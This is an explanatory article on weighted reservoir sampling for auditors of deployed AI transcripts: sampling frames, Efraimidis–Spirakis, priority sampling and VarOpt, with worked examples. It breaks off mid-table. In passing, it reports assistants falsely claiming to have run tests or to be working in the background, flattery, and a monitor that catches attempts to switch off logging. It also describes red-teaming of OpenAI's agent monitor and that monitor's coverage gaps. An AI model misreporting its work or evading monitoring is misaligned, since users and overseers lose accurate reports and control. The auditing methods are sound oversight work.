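# Weighted reservoir sampling for auditing deployed AI systems

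## What an auditor of a deployed AI system samples from, and why a sample is needed

Weighted reservoir sampling draws a random sample of fixed size in a single pass through a sequence of unknown length, giving some items a higher chance of selection than others. The unweighted version dates from the era of magnetic tape, when a second pass through the tape could be very slow. An auditor of a deployed AI system has a similar problem, because the system produces conversations continuously and the few that matter are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

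The auditor may be a safety team inside the company that built the system, an outside evaluator or a regulator. The auditor samples transcripts, each of which is the stored record of one conversation or one agent run. In an agent run, a model works through a task on its own and calls tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a transcript can contain: the user's messages, the model's replies and sometimes its written reasoning, the tool calls, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The transcripts, in the order the system produces them, form the stream, which has no known end.

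### What the auditor wants to know

One question for an auditor is what share of transcripts contain a known failure, such as an assistant claiming to have run a test it never ran. Collecting examples of the failure isn't enough to answer this. The auditor also needs to know how the transcripts they read relate to the rest.

An auditor may also want to know whether a given failure has occurred at all. If a developer has promised that its model never does a certain thing, one transcript of the model doing it refutes the promise, however the auditor found it. Confirming the promise is much harder, because a sample can miss a failure that is present in the stream.

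Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures nobody has described yet appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. In the search it reports, OpenAI used language models to read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and look for anything the assistant had done to cause it. They found an assistant that kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, and another that supplied a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows without a warning or a backup. Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which makes worsening mood a useful but modest signal. A search that starts from unhappy users will also tend to miss failures that users enjoyed, such as flattery.

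These questions need different samples. To estimate how often something happens, the auditor must know each transcript's chance of selection. To catch one instance of a known failure, it is best to collect as many suspicious transcripts as possible. To find unknown failures, the auditor also needs transcripts that no detector flags. The auditor has to do all of this with a sample of fixed size.

### The frame

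Decisions made before sampling determine which transcripts can enter the sample. Statisticians call the set of items that can enter a sample the frame. Because a transcript outside the frame has no chance of selection, no later calculation can correct for its exclusion.

Studies of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent, show how filtering narrows a frame. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 1,039,785 transcripts and keeps the 478,498 in English. It then drops conversations that the model refused at once and those labeled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and draws 100,000 at random from the rest. The draw is uniform, but the sample covers ordinary English-language use and can't be used to study jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). A classifier can also narrow the frame. The largest public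 release of WildChat, which *Worth the Wait* (2026) uses to study response times, contains only conversations that no filter flagged as toxic. An auditor who treated that release as the whole stream would underestimate how common toxic exchanges are.

Inside a company, user consent determines which conversations an auditor can sample. For a study that predicts how a new model will behave after release, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Sheahan's search had the same restriction. If people who opt out use the system differently, for instance because they bring it more private troubles, estimates from such a frame will be biased by an amount that auditors cannot measure from the frame alone.

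### Storage, privacy and time to read

Storage is a weak reason for sampling chat transcripts, though people often give it. If a transcript runs to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each token takes up four bytes, ten million transcripts fit on an ordinary laptop. Storage matters more for agent runs, which can be much longer. In the cybersecurity test that Dubois and colleagues use as their example, each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens. The table below takes that maximum as the length of a long run, and assumes three words to every four tokens and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

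| | Chat, 2,000 tokens | Agent run, 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one transcript | 8 kilobytes | 10 megabytes |
| 10 million transcripts | 80 gigabytes | 100 terabytes |
| 10,000 transcripts | 80 megabytes | 100 gigabytes |
| Time to read one | 6 minutes | 125 hours |
| Time to read 10,000 | 1,000 hours | 1.25 million hours |

A large developer can pay for 100 terabytes a month, but a hundred times the traffic would produce 10 petabytes, and an outside auditor would struggle with far less. Reading time is a much tighter limit. Reading ten million chats would take a million hours, or more than 6,000 people working full time for a month, while 10,000 chats would keep about six people busy. If the transcripts are agent runs of the maximum length, even 10,000 are too many to read in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts whole and, for the rest, only the beginning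 and end or a few turns on either side of a moment of interest.

Privacy also limits what an auditor can read and keep, however much storage and staff are available. The usual way to check a classifier is to read what it flags. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, notes that this may be undesirable or infeasible where it exposes users' conversations to human reviewers, and advises keeping detection results only as long as they are needed for monitoring. Where people are allowed to read transcripts, sampling exposes thousands of conversations instead of millions.

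Retention rules also determine when the auditor has to sample. If the developer deletes transcripts after a few weeks, the auditor can't wait until autumn to sample transcripts from the spring, so they have to select transcripts as they arrive, before anyone knows how many there will be.

### Uniform reservoir sampling

An auditor who has paid for six reviewers and 10,000 places in the sample wants exactly 10,000 transcripts, regardless of traffic. Keeping each transcript with a probability of one in a thousand doesn't guarantee that number. It gives about 10,000 transcripts if the system produces ten million in a month, and about 30,000 if traffic triples.

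A reservoir is a store with a fixed number of places that always holds a valid random sample of the stream so far. *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) gives the classic treatment and proves that any method that reads records once, in order, without knowing how many there are must maintain a reservoir of this general kind. The simplest such method is Algorithm R, which Vitter credits to Alan Waterman.

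1. Put the first m transcripts into the m places.
2. When a later transcript arrives, number t in the stream, draw a whole number between 1 and t, each with equal chance.
3. If the number is m or less, the new transcript goes into the place with that number, and the old occupant goes for good. If the number is larger than m, discard the new transcript.

With 10,000 places in the reservoir, transcript number 20,000 enters with probability one half, and transcript number ten million with probability one in a thousand. Early transcripts are more likely to enter, but they then face more chances of being replaced. The two effects cancel exactly, so every transcript is equally likely to be in the final sample.

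The proof is by induction. The claim is that after t transcripts, each of them is in the reservoir with probability m/t. For t = m this is plainly true: all m are in, with probability 1. Now suppose that it holds after t transcripts and that one more arrives. The newcomer enters if the random number, drawn from 1 to t + 1, is at most m, which has probability m/(t + 1). An older transcript was in the reservoir with probability m/t, and it loses its place only if the random number is precisely the number of that place, which has probability 1/(t + 1). So it survives the step with probability t/(t + 1), and its chance of being in the reservoir afterwards is

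m/t × t/(t + 1) = m/(t + 1),

the same as the newcomer's. The claim therefore holds at every step, and after n transcripts each has been kept with probability m/n.

A sample should do more than give each transcript an equal chance. Taking every thousandth transcript from a random starting point does that, but it never picks two neighbours, and it could miss failures that come in bursts or on a timetable. Algorithm R has the stronger property that every possible set of m transcripts is equally likely to be the sample. The proof is a similar induction. Suppose that after t transcripts each set has probability 1/C(t, m), where C(t, m) is the number of ways to choose m transcripts from t. When the next transcript arrives, a set without it must already have been the reservoir, and the new transcript must have failed to enter, which has probability (t + 1 − m)/(t + 1). A set with the new transcript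 can arise from t + 1 − m earlier reservoirs, one for each transcript it might have replaced, and in each case the right replacement has probability 1/(t + 1). In both cases the set has probability (t + 1 − m)/((t + 1) × C(t, m)), which equals 1/C(t + 1, m).

The procedure also requires storing few transcripts. By Vitter's formula, the expected number that enter a reservoir with m places, out of n transcripts, is about m(1 + ln(n/m)). For 10,000 places and ten million transcripts, this is roughly 79,000. The auditor never stores the rest, and can stop at any time with a proper sample of all the transcripts seen so far.

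### Two cases in ten thousand

In this example, a deployed system produces a stream of 10 million transcripts in one month, all of them in the frame, and the reservoir holds 10,000. Failure A occurs in 2,000 transcripts and failure B in 1,000. The auditor knows the length of the stream but not how many transcripts contain each failure.

A uniform reservoir keeps one transcript in a thousand, so the 10,000 will contain, on average, 2 cases of failure A and 1 case of failure B. The reservoir has about a 14% chance of holding no case of A and about a 37% chance of holding no case of B. If the auditor finds 2 cases of A, a standard 95% confidence interval for the monthly total runs from about 240 to about 7,200, which is too wide to be a useful estimate of how often A occurs. The auditor also would not reliably notice a change. If A doubled to 4,000 cases the next month, the auditor would still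 have nearly a one in four chance of finding 2 or fewer.

The sample is unbiased, but it consists mostly of transcripts in which nothing went wrong, and the six reviewers spend their month reading them. A reservoir ten times larger would contain about 20 cases of A, but reviewing it would take about sixty reviewers.

The proposed remedy is a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a transcript is to contain a failure and usually comes from a classifier or a language model. In the example, software scores every transcript as it arrives, and 100,000 of the 10 million score high. These include 1,800 of the 2,000 cases of failure A, so about one in 56 high-scored transcripts contains it, compared with one in 49,500 of the rest. The classifier does not recognise failure B, and all 1,000 cases score low. The auditor turns the score into a weight, a positive number that sets how strongly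 the sampling favours a transcript. High-scored transcripts get a weight of 50, and all others get a weight of 1.

Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling categories that are scarce but important, and give the example of mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. But the number of places is fixed, so each extra place given to a high-scored transcript leaves one fewer for the low-scored ones. Failure B, which was already likely to yield one case or none, becomes even less likely to appear. The sample also stops resembling the stream, so a plain count would make failure A look far more common than it is. To correct for this, the auditor has to know each sampled transcript's inclusion probability, which is the chance that it is in the reservoir when the auditor looks.

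### Why not keep only the alerts

If software has to score every transcript anyway, an auditor could skip sampling and store every transcript that scores above a threshold. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in roughly this way. As the company described the system in March 2026, a language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks the agents' full transcripts, including tool calls and written reasoning, for misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with what the user or the company intended. Human reviewers receive the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the gap was mostly due to custom or local set-ups. According to IT Brief UK, the system had by then monitored tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately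 testing the monitor, and no real conversation had reached the highest level, which covers conduct such as coherent scheming.

Coverage determines which traffic is in the sampling frame, and it varies with the kind of traffic. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks that summer probing OpenAI's internal agent monitoring system, work they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the resulting estimates that the system covered 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only about 75% to 94% of other internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models.

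Monitoring every run is better than sampling one run in 1,000 for catching a dangerous run while somebody can still stop it. It is also better for finding out whether a failure has occurred at all, provided that the monitor can recognise the failure. But an archive of alerts is not enough to calculate a failure rate. Let F be the true number of failures and r the share of them that the monitor flags. By reading the archive, the auditor can discard the false alarms and count the real failures, which gives r × F. To get F, the auditor also needs r, and the evidence about r is in the transcripts that the monitor did not flag, which nobody kept.

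In the running example, an archive of the 100,000 high-scored transcripts contains 1,800 cases of failure A. The monitor catches 90% of 2,000 cases, but the archive would contain the same number if it caught 10% of 18,000. The archive contains no cases of failure B, just as it would if B had never happened. Similarly, dividing OpenAI's 1,000 alerts by tens of millions of runs gives a rate of alerts, which would change if the company adjusted the monitor's instructions, even if the agents behaved the same way.

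OpenAI did compare the monitor with employees' own reports, and according to IT Brief UK it had flagged every interaction that they reported separately. This is reassuring about failures that a person would notice, but those are probably easier to flag. Reports from people are also a poor basis for estimating how often failures occur. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that people under-report many harms, that some users do not report content they went looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. Some record of unflagged traffic is therefore necessary, and OpenAI seems to agree. By October 2026 it had moved to a layered system that runs from probes of a model's internal activations to automated investigation and human response, and OpenAI's *How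 we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes audits of current internal traffic among the ways of evaluating that system.

A weighted reservoir would combine the two approaches, using a score to steer selection while giving everything in the frame a known chance of being selected. As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have published an account of one for transcripts. OpenAI comes nearest with LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluation, but in its short description OpenAI does not mention a reservoir or inclusion probabilities. The closest documented system is at Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues use a weighted reservoir to estimate each day how much of what users see breaks the platform's rules.

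## Drawing a weighted sample from a stream in fixed memory

In Algorithm R, a new transcript's chance of entering the reservoir depends only on how many transcripts have arrived, not on what it contains. In a weighted reservoir, a transcript's chance of being in the final sample also depends on the weights of all the others, including those still to come. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) points to two ways to handle this in a single pass, although a paper from 2006 still listed the general problem as open. M. T. Chao published one in 1982, and Efraimidis and Paul Spirakis published the other in 2006. The second is simpler, and Pinterest uses it.

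### The Efraimidis–Spirakis algorithm

The algorithm gives each transcript a random number, its key, and keeps the m transcripts with the best keys. Transcripts with higher weights are more likely to get good keys.

1. When a transcript arrives, compute its weight w from the risk score and draw a random number U between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the key −ln(U)/w, where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. If the reservoir has a free place, store the transcript with its key.
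4. If the reservoir is full, compare the new key with the largest key inside. If the new key is smaller, the new transcript replaces the one with the largest key. Otherwise discard the new transcript.

Efraimidis and Spirakis originally used the key U^(1/w) and kept the largest keys. Dobi and colleagues use the negative logarithm of that key, −ln(U)/w, and keep the smallest. Both versions keep the same transcripts, because taking the negative logarithm reverses the order of the keys. From here on, "key" means −ln(U)/w.

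Here is a run with six transcripts and two places. Transcript 3 has weight 5 and the others have weight 1.

| Transcript | Weight | U | Key | Result | Reservoir afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.478 | takes a free place | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 1.772 | takes a free place | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.183 | replaces 2 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.598 | discarded | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.073 | replaces 1 | 3, 5 |
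| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.342 | discarded | 3, 5 |

Transcript 3 had a lower U than transcripts 1, 4 and 6. With a weight of 1, its key would have been 0.916 and it would have lost its place in the sample. Its weight of 5 divided that key by five, so it stayed in.

Implementations usually store the keys in a heap, a data structure that keeps the largest key at the top. Rejecting a transcript then takes one comparison, and replacing one takes a number of steps proportional to log m, or about 13 for 10,000 places. Replacements are rare. If high-scored transcripts arrive in no particular order, about 79,000 of the 10 million in the running example ever enter the reservoir, the same number as under uniform sampling.

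Rounding can cause trouble with the U^(1/w) version. Braverman, Ostrovsky and Vorsanger (2015), in *Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams*, note that Efraimidis and Spirakis left open how far finite-precision arithmetic affects their method. In the running example, the 10,000 winning values of U^(1/w) all lie between about 0.9993 and 1. Single-precision arithmetic has only about 11,000 distinct numbers in that range, so many keys would tie. Double precision has trillions, which is enough in practice. Braverman and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids these keys by chaining m single-item samplers, each passing the items it rejects to the next. But its running time grows with m times the length of the stream, or up to 100 billion steps in the running example.

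### Why the smallest keys make a weighted sample

Each key is like the time at which an alarm clock rings. The key is larger than x exactly when U is smaller than exp(−wx), which happens with probability exp(−wx), so the key has an exponential distribution with rate w. On average, a clock with weight 50 rings in a fiftieth of the time that a clock with weight 1 takes.

Let W be the total weight of the transcripts. The probability that no clock has rung by time x is the product of the separate probabilities, exp(−Wx). The probability that no clock has rung by then and that transcript i's clock rings in the next instant dx is w_i × exp(−Wx) dx. Adding this up over all times x gives w_i/W, so each transcript's clock rings first with a probability proportional to the transcript's weight.

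Exponential clocks are also memoryless: if a clock has not rung by time x, its remaining wait has the same distribution as its whole wait had at the start. So after transcript i's clock rings first, the other clocks behave as if they had just started, and transcript j's clock rings next with probability w_j/(W − w_i). A sample made up of the m transcripts with the smallest keys therefore has the same distribution as one drawn one transcript at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of the transcripts that remain. *Forget Without Compromise* (2026), which uses such keys to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep, gives the same explanation.

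The argument holds for a stream of any order or length. A transcript's key never changes, so once m smaller keys have arrived, it can never again be among the m smallest, and the sampler can safely discard the transcript. After every step, the reservoir holds the sample that a second pass over the stream so far would have selected with the same keys.

### From the threshold to an inclusion probability

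When transcripts are drawn one after another, there is no simple formula for a transcript's inclusion probability. Calculating it directly would require summing over every possible sample that contains the transcript, and over every order in which that sample could have been drawn (Ting, 2017, *Adaptive threshold sampling and unbiased estimation*).

Cohen (2015), in *Multi-Objective Weighted Sampling*, gives the standard way round this. Let the threshold t be the (m + 1)st smallest key in the stream, that is, the smallest key that failed to get a place. Now take one transcript with weight w and hold all the other keys fixed. The transcript gets a place if its key is smaller than the m-th smallest of the others, and whenever it does get a place, that m-th smallest key is exactly t. The probability that an exponential clock with rate w rings before time t is

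1 − exp(−wt).

This probability is conditional on the other keys. The reweighted estimate is still unbiased overall, because it is unbiased for every possible set of other keys.

In the run with six transcripts, the threshold is 0.342, the key of transcript 6. Transcript 5, with weight 1, had an inclusion probability of 1 − exp(−0.342), or 29%. Transcript 3, with weight 5, had an inclusion probability of 82%. It was less than three times as likely to be included as transcript 5, despite having five times the weight, because no probability can exceed 1.

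In the running example, the expected number of keys below t is

100,000 × (1 − exp(−50t)) + 9,900,000 × (1 − exp(−t)).

This equals 10,000 when t is about 0.000675. The actual threshold depends on the random draws, but with 10,000 places it rarely differs from that value by more than 2%. At this threshold, a high-scored transcript has about a 3.3% chance of being included, and a low-scored one has about a 0.067% chance. The reservoir holds about 3,320 high-scored transcripts and 6,680 low-scored ones. On average, it contains 60 cases of failure A, compared with 2 in the uniform reservoir, and 0.67 cases of failure B, compared with 1.

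When wt is small, 1 − exp(−wt) is close to wt, and t is close to m/W. The inclusion probability is then roughly

m × w/W.

In the running example W is 14.9 million, and the approximation gives 3.36% for high scores and 0.067% for low ones. Some published versions leave out the m. Dobi and colleagues give the small-fraction approximation as w/W, which is the chance of selection in a single draw, and Efraimidis's sketch of Chao's method has the same error. An auditor who copied the formula would put every inclusion probability 10,000 times too low and estimate 10,000 times too many failures. The error is easy to overlook in code that only reports shares, because the missing factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

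Sources also differ on which key counts as the threshold. Dobi and colleagues store the m-th smallest key, which belongs to a transcript inside the sample, and describe the resulting probabilities as approximate. If all weights are equal, this choice makes estimated totals too high by a factor of m/(m − 1) on average. The excess is 0.01% with 10,000 places but 11% with ten, which matters if the auditor keeps many small reservoirs. The auditor can easily correct this by running the algorithm with m + 1 places, using the largest key as the threshold, and leaving its transcript out of the sample.

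### Two meanings of a weight

The Efraimidis–Spirakis algorithm uses weights to set the probabilities for each separate draw, so a transcript with twice the weight of another is generally not quite twice as likely to end up in the sample. Efraimidis distinguishes this reading of a weight from one in which inclusion probabilities are proportional to the weights.

Efraimidis's example draws two items from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. On the first reading, an item of weight w has inclusion probability 2 × w/5, which is 0.4 for each light item and 0.8 for the heavy one. On the second, the heavy item is drawn first with probability 2/5. If it isn't, the remaining weights are 1, 1 and 2, and it is drawn second with probability 1/2. Its inclusion probability is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The four inclusion probabilities sum to 2, so each light item has probability 1.3/3 ≈ 0.433.

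The first reading, in which an item's inclusion probability is proportional to its weight, fails if an item is too heavy. In a sample of two from items with weights 1, 1, 1 and 4, the heavy item would need a probability of 2 × 4/7, which is more than 1. Methods that use proportional probabilities always include such an item and fill the remaining places in proportion to weight. Drawing items one after another without replacement avoids the problem and includes the heavy item with probability 0.857. In a stream, an item that is too heavy can stop being so as more items arrive. If a fifth item with weight 3 arrives, the total weight rises to 10, and the proportional method's probability of including the item with weight 4 drops from 1 to 0.8.

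This also happens early in the month in the running example, when the reservoir holds a large fraction of the transcripts seen so far and a probability proportional to a weight of 50 would exceed 1. Until about 336,000 transcripts have arrived, roughly a day's traffic, a proportional method keeps every high-scored transcript. At that point the Efraimidis–Spirakis algorithm keeps about 69% of them. By the end of the month, the proportional method keeps 3.36% and Efraimidis–Spirakis keeps 3.32%, a negligible difference. The choice of method matters for an auditor who examines the reservoir early or keeps a large share of a small stream, such as one customer's agent runs.

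### Methods with proportional probabilities

Chao's method needs no keys. It keeps a running total of the weights, and while no transcript is overweight it works as follows.

1. When a transcript with weight w arrives, add w to the total W.
2. Let the transcript in with probability m × w/W.
3. If it enters, remove one of the m earlier occupants, each with the same chance.

Before the step, an older transcript with weight v had an inclusion probability of m × v/(W − w). The new transcript enters the sample with probability m × w/W and replaces one of the m sampled transcripts, chosen uniformly at random, so each of them is removed with probability w/W. Multiplying the older transcript's previous inclusion probability by its chance of staying, (W − w)/W, gives m × v/W, which is again proportional to its weight. The auditor can therefore compute any transcript's inclusion probability from its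 weight, m and the total weight W.

When no transcript is overweight, the running total is enough. Overweight transcripts require more bookkeeping, and sources disagree about how much work this takes. Efraimidis gives constant work per transcript, or log m for an overweight one. Cohen, Duffield and colleagues (2008), in *Stream sampling for variance-optimal estimation of subset sums*, say that Chao's scheme recomputes all the probabilities at every arrival, so the work per transcript grows with the length of the stream. The two accounts seem to describe different implementations.

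Cohen and colleagues' method, VarOpt, produces samples with the same distribution as Chao's but discards information about past transcripts more simply. Each stored transcript has an adjusted weight, which starts as its original weight.

1. Add the new transcript to the reservoir, which now holds m + 1.
2. Find the cut-off c for which the values min(1, adjusted weight/c) add up to m.
3. Remove exactly one transcript, choosing each with probability 1 − min(1, adjusted weight/c). These probabilities add up to 1.
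4. Raise every remaining adjusted weight that is below c to c.

With Efraimidis's four items, the first two fill the two places in the reservoir. When the third arrives, all three adjusted weights are 1, so c is 1.5 and each item leaves with probability 1/3. The two that stay now have adjusted weights of 1.5. The item with weight 2 then arrives, which makes the adjusted weights 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and c is 2.5. The heavy item leaves with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.8. Each light item remains after both steps with probability 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, as intended. The two items left in the reservoir each have an adjusted weight of 2.5, and these add up to 5, the true total.

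VarOpt is named for its guarantee about variance, which measures how much an estimate would scatter if the auditor repeated the sampling. For subsets of any given size, no unbiased method with m places has a lower average variance when estimating a subset's total weight. VarOpt needs a more complicated data structure, and each arrival takes work proportional to log m, but Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 items from a stream of 10 million in only 7% more time than it took to read the stream.

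Priority sampling comes close to this with much simpler code. In *Priority sampling estimating arbitrary subset sums*, Duffield, Lund and Thorup divide each weight by a random number U and keep the m items with the highest results. This is the same as keeping the m items with the smallest keys U/w, so an auditor can turn the Efraimidis–Spirakis algorithm into priority sampling by changing one line. The threshold t is again the (m + 1)st smallest key, and the same argument gives an inclusion probability of min(1, wt). This probability is proportional to the weight until it reaches 1, so overweight transcripts need no special treatment.

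The researchers, then at AT&T, devised the method for Internet traffic, where they wanted to ask questions that nobody had thought of when the sample was drawn. For example, once analysts had worked out what the Slammer worm's traffic looked like, they could trace its history in records that routers had already sampled. An auditor who first learns of failure B in the autumn can search the spring's reservoirs in the same way, if they still exist.

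Daliri, Freire and colleagues (2023) prove in *Simple Analysis of Priority Sampling* that the variances of the method's individual weight estimates add up to at most W²/(m − 1). The corresponding bound for threshold sampling, which has a fixed cut-off and a variable sample size, is W²/m, and no method with an average of m places can improve on that bound in general. With 10,000 places, the difference is negligible. In *On the variance of subset sum estimation*, Szegedy and Thorup compare average variances over all subsets of a given size. By their formula, the average variance of priority sampling with one extra place is at most (n − 1)/(n − q) times that of the best possible method, where n is the length of the stream and q is the size of the subset. This factor is 1.0002 for a failure that occurs in 2,000 of 10 million transcripts, and 2 for a subset that covers half the stream.

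These results are about sums of weights, but an auditor already knows the weights and wants to count failures, which can be found only by reading. Szegedy and Thorup note that the same estimates remain unbiased when the quantity of interest differs from the weight, as in a survey that samples houses by address and then asks about income. The precision of the estimates then depends on how well the weights track failures, so a method that is optimal for weights can do poorly for a type of failure that doesn't raise the score.

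| Method | Inclusion probability | Work per transcript | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efraimidis–Spirakis | 1 − exp(−wt) | one comparison, log m on entry | nothing exactly, but each draw follows the weights |
| Chao | m × w/W, at most 1 | constant if nothing is overweight | same as VarOpt |
| Priority sampling | min(1, wt) | one comparison, log m on entry | variance of single weights, to within one place |
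| VarOpt | min(1, w/c) | up to log m | average variance for subsets of every size |

Efraimidis–Spirakis is a sensible default for most audits of large streams because it is short enough for an outsider to check and merges easily. Cohen and colleagues construct extreme weights for which it does worse than VarOpt by a factor that grows with log m, but in the running example the inclusion probabilities barely differ. Priority sampling is better if some transcripts must stay in the sample, such as those in which a monitor detected an attempt to switch off logging. VarOpt is worth the extra code when the auditor estimates totals over large parts of the stream, such as all coding traffic. Chao's method suits a single server with moderate weights and little memory for keys.

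An auditor could also sample with replacement, so that one transcript can fill several places. The places are then independent, which simplifies some statistics. *Weighted Reservoir Sampling With Replacement from Data Streams* (Meligrana and Fazzone, 2024) gives a fast one-pass algorithm for this. In the running example, repeats would waste about 60 of the 10,000 places. Dobi and colleagues support both kinds of sampling at Pinterest and report similar estimates, typically with slightly lower variance without replacement. *StreamSampling.jl* (2026), a library for the Julia programming language, includes the Efraimidis–Spirakis algorithm and methods with replacement.

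### Skipping ahead and merging

The basic algorithm draws 10 million random numbers to fill 10,000 places. Efraimidis describes a shortcut that draws far fewer. Let T be the current largest key in the reservoir. An arriving transcript with weight w gets in with probability 1 − exp(−wT), so the total weight that passes before the next entry is exponentially distributed with rate T. The algorithm draws that total once, as −ln(U)/T, and subtracts the weight of each arriving transcript from it. The transcript that brings the remainder to zero or below enters the reservoir, with a key drawn at random from those below T.

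In the running example, this takes about 150,000 random numbers. The saving matters less to an auditor than to somebody sampling network packets, because software still has to score every transcript to find its weight, and scoring one with a language model takes vastly more computation than generating a random number. Skipping also leaves the smallest rejected key unknown, because the transcripts that the algorithm passes over never get keys. Running with m + 1 places solves this too.

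A large AI service runs on many servers, and sending every transcript through one machine would be slow. Instead, each server can keep its own m + 1 smallest keys, and a central machine can pool them and keep the m + 1 smallest overall. This loses nothing, because a transcript whose key is among the m + 1 smallest overall must also be among the m + 1 smallest on its own server. *Sketch-Based Estimation of Subpopulation-Weight* (2008) uses the same rule to combine samples, and the rule also works for priority sampling. The servers must draw their random numbers independently and turn scores into weights in the same way. If one server runs an older scorer, the merged sample is still valid, but only with the weights each server actually used.

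Cohen suggests computing U from a transcript's identifier with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. Every server then computes the same U for the same transcript, so logging a conversation twice doesn't give it a second chance of being sampled.

A shared threshold reduces traffic between servers. According to *Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams* (2019), the items with keys below any threshold form a valid sample, though its size varies. Servers that know the current overall threshold can discard items with keys above it. The central machine can also merge VarOpt reservoirs. It pools the stored transcripts, treats their adjusted weights as original weights, and runs VarOpt on the pool. Each server needs room for at least as many transcripts as the final sample will contain.

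### Limits in bytes

So far the reservoir has held a fixed number of transcripts, but storage budgets are set in gigabytes, and agent runs can be a thousand times as long as chats. Deleting the longest transcripts whenever space runs short biases the sample against long runs.

Suppose that a sample with equal weights holds 10,000 transcripts: 9,900 chats of 8 kilobytes and 100 agent runs of 10 megabytes. They take up about 1,080 megabytes, so if the limit is 500 megabytes, deleting the longest transcripts first removes 58 of the agent runs and no chats. The remaining 42 runs still carry the inclusion probabilities that the threshold implies, but their real chance of staying in the sample was much lower. Any estimate for a failure that occurs only in agent runs comes out 58% too low on average. If the failure makes runs longer, for instance because the agent gets stuck and keeps trying workarounds,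 the deletions could remove every case.

*Adaptive threshold sampling* (Ting, 2022) gives an extreme example of a bad threshold rule. A survey sets the threshold at the smallest key belonging to any woman and keeps only people with keys below it. No woman can be sampled, so no reweighting can make the estimate account for women. The general condition in Ting's earlier paper is that the rule must not "peek" at the keys inside the sample, which means that changing a kept transcript's key to any other value below the threshold must not change the threshold.

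A byte limit can meet this condition. When the reservoir is over its limit, the auditor removes the transcript with the largest key, whatever its length, and repeats this until the rest fits. The smallest key removed so far becomes the threshold, and only transcripts with smaller keys can enter, even if there is free space. Removing a 10-megabyte run may free enough space for a thousand chats, but letting in chats with keys above the threshold would again favour short transcripts.

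In the example, this rule keeps about 4,600 transcripts, of which around 46 are agent runs. The sample is less than half the size, but each transcript's probability of selection is still 1 − exp(−wt). An auditor who wants to fit more transcripts in the same space can divide each weight by the transcript's length. Long runs are then less likely to be selected, but their probabilities are known, so the estimates can allow for this.

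### What to store

Ting writes that if an analyst cannot estimate the sampling probabilities, "the sample is almost useless in data analysis". The fields needed to estimate them take up perhaps a hundred bytes per transcript, so there is no reason to leave any out.

| Stored with | Field | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Each transcript | Weight at the time of the draw | gives the inclusion probability, together with the threshold |
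| | Key | needed for replacing, merging and shrinking the sample |
| | Scorer version, and the rule from score to weight | shows where the weight came from after the scorer changes |
| | Time of arrival | allows estimates by day or week, and weights that fade with age |
| The reservoir | Threshold | gives the inclusion probability |
| | Number of places and sampling method | determines which formula applies |
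| | Count of transcripts seen and their total weight | provides a check on the sample |

The correction must use the weight that the algorithm used when it processed the transcript. If the developer later improves the classifier and rescores the stored transcripts, the new scores may help reviewers decide what to read first, but the inclusion probabilities still depend on the old weights. Overwriting the old weights would make the correction wrong for every transcript whose score changed.

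Keeping the keys also lets the auditor shrink the sample later. If the budget covers reading only 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, the 1,000 with the smallest keys are a valid weighted sample of the whole stream, and the 1,001st-smallest key is their threshold.

The counts help catch mistakes, especially if high and low scores are counted separately. In the running example, 3,320 high-scored transcripts with an inclusion probability of 3.32% should represent about 100,000 in the stream. If the log shows 150,000, either something between the scorer and the reservoir is losing transcripts, or the stored weights are not the ones the algorithm used.

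## Correcting for the weights when estimating how often a failure occurs

At the end of the month in the running example, the weighted reservoir holds about 60 cases of failure A among its 10,000 transcripts. An auditor who took that share as the failure rate would report 0.6%, when the true rate is 0.02%, and would estimate about 60,000 cases in the whole stream instead of 2,000. The same method underestimates failure B. The reservoir holds 0.67 cases of it on average, which scales up to about 670 instead of 1,000. Failure A is twice as common as failure B in the stream but about 90 times as common in the sample.

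### Comparisons within an uncorrected sample

The weights can inflate the failure rate more in one group of transcripts than in another, depending on how the transcripts in each group score, so an auditor can't reliably compare groups using uncorrected rates.

Suppose 1 million of the 10 million transcripts are about health. Medical vocabulary raises the classifier's scores, so half of the 100,000 high-scoring transcripts are about health. Failure A is equally common in health and non-health transcripts, and 90% of its cases score high in both groups.

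| | Health | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the stream | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
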